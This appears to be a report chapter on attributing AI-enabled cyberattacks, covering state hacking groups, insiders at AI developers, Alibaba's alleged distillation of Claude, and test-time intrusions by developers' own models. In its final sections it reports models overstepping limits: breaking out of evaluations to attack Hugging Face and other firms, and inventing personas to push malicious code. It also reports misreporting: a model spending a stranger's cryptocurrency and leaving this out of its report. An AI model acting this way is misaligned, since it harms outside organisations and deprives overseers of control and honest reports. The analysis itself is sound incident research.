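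Some of the group's activity looks like work for a government. It built thirteen AI agents that ran on a schedule and collected documents, including published military doctrine and US government contract notices. Another system summarised and scored this material in the style of intelligence reports and sent the results to a distribution portal. Anthropic wrote that the collection was "aligned with state intelligence priorities". The group also scouted the networks of foreign governments and diplomatic agencies and tried to exploit security equipment belonging to several of them.

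Other parts look more like a business or a way to get hired. AI agents examined the software inside firewalls and similar devices around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in one month. The working exploits went into what Anthropic calls a "private exploit portfolio". A government would want these exploits, but so would a security company or a criminal broker, and they would also impress a prospective employer.

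Anthropic also wrote that the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions "exclusively" on victims inside China. The group broke into an education technology company, took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data, and reached the live systems of a retailer. But Anthropic also reports that the group retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Both statements can be true if AI agents got those records automatically, or from a database open to the internet, without anyone working inside the agency's network. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the word "exclusively".

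There are at least three plausible explanations:

- They were state actors. This fits the intelligence-style reports and the interest in foreign governments. It doesn't fit the Chinese victims so well, because Chinese authorities have easier ways to get data from a Chinese retailer. They might still break in secretly if they were investigating the company or didn't want it to know.
- They were contractors in the making. Students who hoped to work for a security company with government clients might copy the work that such companies do, and practise on targets close to home. This fits the internship, the job interview and the exploit research. The group may even have had a first customer, since someone presumably read the reports on the portal.
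- They were freelancers who would sell to anyone. Personal data and exploits both have buyers. But a pile of summaries of public military documents is an odd thing for a freelancer to produce without a customer in mind.

The second explanation seems the best because it accounts for both the foreign intelligence topics and the Chinese victims without assuming that a government ordered everything. It isn't much better than the first, though, and both could be partly true. An intelligence service might have commissioned the reports while the students carried out the domestic break-ins for themselves. The students' age doesn't settle the question, since an intelligence officer can pay a student.

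The most useful missing evidence is who had access to the distribution portal. If officials read it and requested particular topics, that would show that they directed the collection, but if the only readers were the operators and their friends, it might have been a student project. Until someone publishes such evidence, it is probably best to record the sponsor as unknown. "State-linked" would suggest more than Anthropic has shown, because sharing a state's interest in foreign militaries doesn't show that the operators worked for it.

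### GREYVIBE, between crime and the state

On 28 May 2026, the Finnish security firm WithSecure (2026) announced that it had found a previously undocumented group, GREYVIBE, which had been attacking Ukrainian targets since at least August 2025. Most of the evidence came from the victims' side and the attackers' own tools. Hassan Nejad writes in *GREYVIBE* that a design flaw in LegionRelay, one of the group's programs, let WithSecure watch some of the group's activity over an extended period. The firm thinks the group probably used a language model to help write LegionRelay.

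One GREYVIBE campaign used fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs. The attackers posed as women on Telegram, gained the trust of men, including Ukrainian soldiers, and sent them to a site that installed spyware. Later versions of the site offered live calls that could record the victim's voice and face. WithSecure found signs that the group had used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. The group used AI to make pictures, write malware and produce commands for computers it had already broken into.

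WithSecure stated its confidence separately for each claim, which makes its attribution much easier to assess than Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002:

| Claim about GREYVIBE | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Its activities align with Russian state interests | High |
| It has ties to the wider cybercrime world | Moderate |
| Its members include current or former cybercriminals | Low to moderate |
| It is a continuation of UAC-0098, a group that probably included former members of the TrickBot gang | Low likelihood |

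The operators spoke Russian, set their machines to Moscow time and mostly worked Moscow office hours. Some of their behavior would be surprising from experienced spies. They uploaded test versions of their malware to VirusTotal, where security researchers could find them, and gave early files names like "totallyunsus". They also installed cryptocurrency miners on a few victims' computers. Mining earns money but slows the computer, which could alert someone a spy wanted to watch quietly.

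WithSecure initially thought that only GREYVIBE used the malware PhantomRelay, but later found a basic version in criminal campaigns that seemed unrelated. The criminals and GREYVIBE might have bought it from the same developer, or someone might have moved from one group to the other. Code that appears exclusive to one group can therefore be weaker evidence of who is behind an attack than investigators first believe.

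Hassan Nejad suggests three possible relationships between the criminals and the Russian state. The criminals may have joined a state-backed group, which would probably be employment. They may work independently on tasks that the state sets, which would be direction. Or state and criminal operators may have formed a mixed team. But criminals who support the war could also have chosen the targets themselves, without any prior relationship with the state, and offered the results to the military afterwards. That would be alignment at first, and would become direction only if officials then started asking for more.

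GREYVIBE's surveillance of Ukrainian soldiers is the main reason to doubt that it worked only for itself. A soldier's contacts, photographs and location are worth much more to the Russian military than to a fraudster. I would therefore class GREYVIBE as state-linked, but only just, because WithSecure found no definite connection to a known state group and no orders or payments.

### What Google reports about state groups

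Google follows more state groups than Anthropic has described, but a group that asks Gemini a question isn't necessarily using AI in an attack. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as other people do. The examples below are from that report, except for the Iranian case, two of the North Korean groups, and LameHug, the malware that Ukraine's emergency team attributed to APT28. The Iranian case and those two groups are from SiliconANGLE (2025), which drew on Google's findings from November 2025.

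| Country | Group | Use of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | UNC2814 | Looked for flaws in router software while posing as a security expert | Research |
| China | APT27 | Developed a tool for managing relay devices that hide an attacker's location | Preparation |
| China (suspected) | Unnamed | Ran the Hexstrike and Strix agents against a Japanese technology firm | Attack on a real target |
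| North Korea | APT45 | Sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits | Preparation |
| North Korea | MASAN and PUKCHONG | Supported cryptocurrency theft and exploit development | Mostly unclear |
| Iran | APT42 | Experimented with an agent that turned plain questions into database searches for personal information | Data analysis |
| Russia | APT28 | Used LameHug to request commands from a model while running on a victim's computer | Intrusion |

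The stage matters because research can be useful to a spy without leading to a break-in. If APT45 only tests an exploit in its own laboratory, there is no cyberattack to count. If it later uses the exploit on a bank, the attack is AI-enabled, but the bank's investigators might never learn that AI was involved. The Japanese case is clearer because the agents were probing a real company, although Google doesn't report that they got in.

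Accounts of Google's later reports suggest that state groups are doing more with AI. Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, reported Google's finding in September that Iranian and Chinese hackers were using language models to build attack infrastructure, create fake identities and get around organisations' security. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to frameworks that coordinate several agents. That statement covers attackers in general, so it may not apply to every state group in the table.

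John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, went further in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, saying that AI had benefited these actors' operations. He is probably right that nearly every capable group now uses AI for something. But the more groups use it, the less investigators learn from finding that a state group has a Gemini account. They still need to connect the AI use to a particular attack, as Google did when it saw UNC6418 research email addresses and then send phishing messages to them.

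Guru and colleagues also found that AI was used more for preparation than for intrusion among the accounts Anthropic banned. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. These figures combine criminals, state groups and others, so we can't tell from them whether states are more likely than criminals to use AI during a break-in. GTG-1002 did use Claude during break-ins, but it was the highest-risk case in the set.

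SiliconANGLE also reported that state-sponsored groups were the most prolific adopters in Google's November 2025 findings. This may partly reflect whom Google watches, since its analysts have tracked many of these groups for years and can recognise them when they open an account, unlike a new criminal with no history. The findings would also leave out groups that run private models, which a well-funded intelligence service is better placed to do than most criminals.

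The countries in these reports are also a selective sample. The attacks described here are linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and American companies that share information with US authorities reported most of them. American and allied intelligence agencies also break into foreign computer systems, and they may well use AI to do it. The absence of these agencies from the companies' published cases is very weak evidence that they don't use AI this way.

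## Staff of AI developers who act on purpose

"Insider threat" is used for at least three acts by people who work at AI developers:

1. Theft from the employer. An engineer copies the design of a new chip and takes it to a competitor.
2. Sabotage of the employer. An engineer who didn't get a promotion corrupts a training run, the long computation that produces a model.
3. An attack on outsiders. An engineer uses an unreleased model, with its safeguards switched off, to break into a hospital and demand a ransom.

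Only the attack on the hospital fully matches the fear that staff will launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on outsiders. Theft and sabotage harm the developer, and an employee can commit either without using AI. A theft could lead to later attacks, for example if the engineer sold a stolen model to an extortion gang, but the gang would be carrying out those attacks.

As of December 2026, none of the documented cases below involves an AI developer's staff attacking outsiders. The three that involve staff concern theft or sabotage, and they differ greatly in how much has been proved.

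| Person and employer | Act | Status | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft | Convicted of stealing trade secrets, appealing | None |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Secret recording, a kind of theft if the allegation is true | Charged, not convicted | Alleged advice and document searches |
| An intern, ByteDance | Sabotage | Accused and sued by the employer | AI models were the target |

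### Linwei Ding

Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

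In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice announced the verdict in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, but that press release is out of date because the trial judge acquitted him of the espionage charges in August and upheld only the theft conviction. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that the evidence didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

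Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He was appealing in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case shows that a trial can establish who took files without establishing whether a state sponsored the theft. Nobody had to infer the thief's identity from network addresses or working hours. Prosecutors also had evidence that Ding wanted the Chinese state's approval. He had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's municipal government, and his presentations to investors emphasised China's policy of developing AI. But an ambitious founder would do both even if no official had asked for Google's files. In October the US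 government sanctioned Ding's company, along with an investment firm and three related entities. The sanctions don't settle whether a state directed him, because a government can impose them without proving that to a jury.

Ding's theft also wasn't an AI-enabled cyberattack. The stolen material was about AI, but no published account describes him using a model to take it, and he started copying files six months before the release of ChatGPT.

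### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive meeting room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into one of the television's USB ports. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

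On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025 and is accused of planting a bug. The complaint alleges that cameras recorded him on several dates near a room he had no authority to use. A hidden camera also filmed him checking the device, according to the FBI affidavit described in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Security staff allegedly found a second recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

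Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries a maximum of five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, and he is presumed innocent. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

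Two of the allegations involve AI. Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's spouse contained prompts about installing and disguising a recording device. Prosecutors would still need to show who typed the prompts, because someone else could have used the account. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes a court filing alleging that Alfozan used one of OpenAI's internal employee tools to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

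The Tom's Guide headline *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* fairly summarizes these allegations, but they don't describe an AI-enabled cyberattack. Hiding a microphone is a physical act. If the recorder had also copied data from the television or the office network, that would have been a computer intrusion, but the published allegations cover only audio. The chatbot's contribution would be advice, the lowest degree of AI use. The document searches are closer to what a staff insider does, since an outsider couldn't have used the tool. But they targeted OpenAI itself, and searching for documents an employee is allowed to read isn't a break-in.

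#### Who might have wanted the recordings

Prosecutors have cited Alfozan's ties to Saudi Arabia, mainly to argue that he might flee. They allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) quotes one message, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", to which Alfozan allegedly replied "100" to show that he agreed. The Saudi consulate offered to help arrange bail. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the United States.

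All of this evidence connects Alfozan to Saudi officials or royalty, but it includes no instruction to record anyone. A government that wanted to hire an OpenAI engineer might send the same messages, and consulates often help jailed citizens. The alleged searches about meetings with Saudi ministers are more suggestive, because the results would have been useful to a Saudi official preparing for those meetings, though they might also have interested an engineer considering a job in Saudi Arabia.

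A judge ordered Alfozan held on 19 October and allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. In their motion, defence lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and none to support what the lawyers called speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly presumed their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Any sponsor is therefore unknown. Neither ruling is strong evidence about his guilt, because bail decisions mostly concern whether a defendant will return to court.

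### The ByteDance intern

The clearest allegation of sabotage at an AI developer comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models in a research project. Online posts had claimed that the sabotage affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. It then sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

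Both sides of the dispute over the damage had reasons to misstate it. An anonymous post about a huge loss attracts more readers than one about a delayed experiment, and a company doesn't want customers to think an intern can wreck its models. The sum ByteDance asked for roughly indicates how much it thought it could recover, but not how much it lost.

If ByteDance's account is right, the intern used access from a job at an AI developer to carry out a disruption by computer, and the victim was again the employer, whose AI was damaged. The incident would count as an AI-enabled cyberattack only if the intern had also used a model to carry it out, for instance to write the interfering code, and ByteDance didn't say that the intern did.

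### People who resemble staff insiders

Some cases have two of the three features that matter, which are a trusted position, AI assistance and an attack on outsiders.

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter are twin brothers who worked for a company that hosted data for US government agencies. According to charges announced in December 2025, the company fired them in February of that year, and within minutes Muneeb began deleting about 96 databases of government information. About a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

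This is alleged sabotage by insiders with AI advice, but the hosting company wasn't an AI developer, and anyone could have used the chatbot. The brothers were therefore external actors to the chatbot's developer. If the databases were already gone when the chatbot was asked the question, AI may have helped with concealment but had no part in the damage.

North Korean workers who get remote jobs under false identities are harder to classify, because they have an insider's access but act under a state's direction. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, revealed that it had hired one. The applicant used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, passed four video interviews, and started loading malware as soon as the company's laptop arrived. KnowBe4 detected the activity and said it had lost no data. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that other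 North Korean workers were using Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the technical work they had been hired for.

Many of these workers mainly want the salary, which helps fund the North Korean government. A worker who uses a chatbot to write ordinary software for an employer has committed fraud to get the job, but hasn't attacked a computer system. If such a worker joined an AI developer and used its unreleased model to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, that would be a staff attack on outsiders, sponsored by North Korea. Counting it only as a staff case would be misleading, because better pay or morale wouldn't have prevented it.

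#### Contractors and stolen staff accounts

Contractors count as staff here because they can have much the same access as employees. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. One member reportedly had access through work for a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

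If that account is correct, it is the closest of these cases to the feared one, because someone used a job connected to an AI developer to reach a model that the public couldn't use. Using a model without permission wrongs the developer, but the account includes no attack on anyone else. A report of unauthorised access doesn't establish how people used the model, and the group reportedly wasn't using Mythos for hacking.

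An outsider can also look exactly like an employee in a company's logs. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, went from a bug in OpenAI's community forum to the company's internal code repository in less than 72 hours. They used Claude models to help combine two serious flaws and take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected an account to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had access to the repository. The researchers submitted one harmless proposed change to prove they had access, and stopped without reading the source code.

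If a criminal had done the same and then used an internal model to attack a bank, OpenAI's logs would have recorded the instructions under an employee's account.

### Alibaba and the harvesting of Claude's answers

Staff of one AI developer can also act against another. In September 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest "distillation attack" it had measured. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate technique but objects to rivals doing it covertly and without permission.

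According to Anthropic, the operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They saved the results and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen models. They hid their identity by using pools of fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

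Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. An earlier letter to two US senators listed 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The periods overlap, so the totals can't be added, but they can both be right. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges took place in May and early June, the remaining 122 million would average about 2.2 million a day until the end of July, which is below the reported peak. The account numbers are harder to compare because Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted them the same way.

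Only Anthropic can see these exchanges, and Alibaba is its competitor. The American radio station 93.5 The Lloyd carried a news report that sensibly kept the words "allegedly" and "accounts it described as fraudulent".

#### Is it a cyberattack?

The answer depends on which part of the practice one looks at.

- Stolen keys and logins. Anthropic says that the proxy services supplying such campaigns often use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Using someone else's key is unauthorised access under almost any definition.
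- Fake accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so people there who open accounts under false names obtain access that it would have refused. The broad NIST definition of a cyberattack arguably includes this. But they get in by lying on a form, and it seems closer to fraud than to hacking.
- The questions themselves. An account holder who asks Claude a question and keeps the answer is using the service as it was built to be used, even if the contract forbids training a rival model on the answers.
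- Getting round technical controls. Anthropic hides Claude's raw reasoning behind a coded reference. It accuses two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of saving these references and getting Claude to turn them back into the full text in a new session. Defeating a control to obtain hidden data looks much more like an intrusion.

It is therefore better to leave distillation out of a count of cyberattacks unless there is evidence of stolen access or a defeated control. Anthropic's figure of 151 million is a count of exchanges, and it doesn't show how many used stolen keys. Counting every exchange as an attack would produce a total far larger than any other number about AI-enabled cybercrime.

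Calling the campaign AI-enabled is also questionable, because Claude supplied the answers that the operators wanted, which is different from helping them break in. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, is a clearer case of AI assistance, because Anthropic says the company used Claude to write the software for its distillation work.

Fortune (2026) compared similar accusations from February with Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who had accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic is consistent in how it treats other people's work, but not to whether anyone stole an API key.

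Even if the Alibaba campaign were a cyberattack, it wouldn't be a staff insider attack. Alibaba employees have no special access to Claude, so they would be outsiders to Anthropic. They would presumably also be doing what their employer wanted, whereas a staff insider misuses a position of trust. Anthropic describes a similar case at Zhipu, another Chinese developer, and explicitly calls the people involved employees. It says they gave up trying to harvest the hacking skills of its Fable model and switched to models whose safeguards they thought were weaker. In cases like these the company is the suspected sponsor, though "affiliated with Alibaba" doesn't specify who at the company approved the work.

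### What OpenAI employees said about security

Several OpenAI employees had warned about security before the recording device turned up. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried in November 2026, that staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Staff had taken these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

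Their main complaint was that OpenAI gave too many people access to too much information. It kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. It also said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments.

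The Hacktron researchers' route into the repository supports the worry about broad access, though the complaints come from unnamed people and may reflect hindsight. OpenAI also appears to have taken the problem seriously. One source said that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. This was before anyone found the recorder, so that discovery can't have prompted the move.

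OpenAI has also kept at least one breach from the public. In early 2023 an intruder got into its internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology. The company told staff and the board but not the public, because the intruder took no customer or partner data and it believed he or she was an individual without government ties, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The intruder was apparently an outsider, but a company could also keep an attack by an employee private, so a lack of reported staff attacks may not mean that they are rare.

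Most of these warnings concern theft, but one bears more directly on attacks against outsiders. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to say OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives said the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models attacked outside organisations without anyone intending it.

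Poor monitoring would also help an employee who did intend an attack. An engineer could give an internal model a vague task and, after the model broke into a hospital, say that it was a test that went wrong. To determine whether it was an honest mistake, sabotage of a test, or a deliberate attack, investigators would need the exact instructions, a record of who had removed any safeguards, and evidence of what the engineer did when the break-in began, such as whether they stopped the model and reported it or asked it to copy the patient records.

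DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that, after the recording case, researchers called for AI companies to tighten employees' access to sensitive information. Such limits would make theft harder, but they would do less to stop an engineer from misusing an unreleased model that their job requires them to run every day. To prevent that, a developer would need to log what its staff do with its models and have someone other than those staff read the logs.

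## Attacks by developers' own models during training and testing

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. A common method is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Testers often turn off the safeguards that would make a public model refuse, to measure the full extent of the model's abilities. A test becomes an attack when the model goes beyond the practice computers and targets a real organisation.

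Suppose a model in a capture-the-flag test can't find the flag and breaks into a real dentist's computers to look for it. People set the task and ran the model, but nobody chose the dentist as a target, so this is a test attack. If an engineer had given the model the dentist's network address, the engineer would be a staff insider. The test attack would become a deliberate one if an engineer noticed the break-in and let it continue out of curiosity.

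### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of attribution because the attacker is now known. Hugging Face investigated without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI later identified its own models as the source. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
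|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal system, fixes some flaws and later resumes testing |
| 9 July | An agent takes over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company |
| 11 July | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
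| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Stuck agents left the test environment and looked for answers elsewhere. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, with some help from the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

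The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the flag, but some had read that the test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Nobody therefore benefited from the attack, whereas the Diamond Model assumes that some customer stands to gain from an intrusion.

#### What the victim could work out

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attacker's actions, and used AI to reconstruct the timeline in hours. It correctly concluded that an agent system had run the whole intrusion, and noticed that the system seemed to be based on a security-research tool. But it didn't know which model was involved, or that the model's own developer had reduced the safeguards. It suggested instead that someone had either got past the safeguards of a commercial model or used an openly downloadable model without any.

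The usual clues wouldn't have led directly to OpenAI. The attack came partly through the Modal customer's application, which was left open to anyone on the internet by the customer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on four services during the attack, including one as a relay and another to store data. Tracing the application and accounts would have led an investigator to several innocent account holders. An analyst who judged by the attackers' skill might have suspected an intelligence service, since the agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

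The agents were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, which was probably the best clue to the attacker's identity. Those answers would be useful to a model taking the test but of little use to a spy or an extortionist.

After OpenAI's confirmation, Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue wrote that his company had suspected a "frontier lab", meaning a developer of the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The suspicion was correct, but Hugging Face hadn't mentioned it on 16 July, so it is hard to know how confident the company was before OpenAI's confirmation. Hugging Face also couldn't have told from sophistication alone whether the agent came from OpenAI, another developer, or a thief with access to an advanced model.

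OpenAI could settle the question because it had the agents' logs, but it was slow to notice the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had been told. The timing is consistent with this, since Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement when it published its disclosure on 16 July.

The attribution is about as strong as a public attribution can be. OpenAI made an embarrassing admission, its account fits Hugging Face's records, and outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, checked the main findings. Hugging Face might still not know who attacked it if OpenAI had not matched its own logs to Hugging Face's announcement.

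### Other completed intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The incidents came from six runs, about one in 23,500, because four runs attacked the same company. All three involved exercises from Irregular, an outside testing firm. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake had left the connection open.

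- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
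- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

In the Mythos 5 case, no person selected the victim, and neither did the model, which had no information about the security company when it published the package. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

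In August, Anthropic found records that its earlier search had missed, including those of a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, a much broader set that included training and tests unrelated to hacking. It found no other case of similar or greater severity, though there may have been milder ones.

OpenAI and Meta also disclosed intrusions during Irregular's exercises. OpenAI's model had attacked a website that happened to share a name with a fictional target. Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw at another company, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's (2026) *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*. Irregular called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". The firm wouldn't go into detail when The Record asked whether other clients had the same problem (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents,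 won't say if there were more*).

About six weeks later, Google confirmed that Gemini had also broken into three companies in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found publicly exposed login details in the other two. Willison notes that Google had known since July and disclosed the intrusions only when the Wall Street Journal asked about them in September. Google said the intrusions hadn't warranted disclosure because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it identified the company as real.

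Google's reasons are relevant to how serious the intrusions were, but the incidents were still intrusions. The public also had an interest in knowing that a fourth developer's tests had gone wrong, even if no company lost data. Anthropic published its own case even though its research model also stopped when it recognised a real target.

Another set of intrusions happened during tasks that didn't call for hacking. In *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reported in October that OpenAI models asked to look up public data had broken into live systems and copied non-public records. Another model needed funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet without permission and didn't mention this in its report. Test cryptocurrency normally has no market value, so the loss was probably small.

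The same month, a New York Times reporter at the Australian parliament wrote that OpenAI had added monitoring after a "Medicare breach" so that staff could stop training immediately if models misused the internet. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The word "breach" suggests a completed intrusion, but the passage Willison quotes includes no details of what the models reached or took.

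### Failed attacks, spam and unwanted traffic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own tests had targeted real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. The actions came from 10 of those runs, and most were part of one long effort by a single agent.

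| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. Most of the attacks in this case failed, whereas in Anthropic's three incidents models got into real organisations' systems.

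Such behaviour occurred in a far higher proportion of runs at AISI than in Anthropic's review, but the two figures measure different things. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and set them a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made it appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many exercises and included every run in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet.

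The RubyGems case is harder to classify. In May, RubyGems, a public store of software packages for the Ruby programming language, suspended new sign-ups after a flood of malicious and junk packages. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* quoted a board member who called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". In September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. If they are right, the attack succeeded in disrupting the store, which had to stop accepting new users, whether or not the agents entered any private system. The case would also show that an attack made during testing can look like ordinary spam for months.

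The three researchers and a colleague, Slade Byrd, had also found OpenAI agents exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks to collaborate on a web-research task. Anyone can edit a public wiki, so posting there isn't a break-in, but it can damage the site and waste its volunteers' time.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and found that OpenAI's agents had edited wiki pages, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and sent heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to a public database. Only the attempt on the note-taking tool is clearly an attack. The traffic would also count as one if it had knocked the database offline, but the foundation didn't report an outage in its statement.

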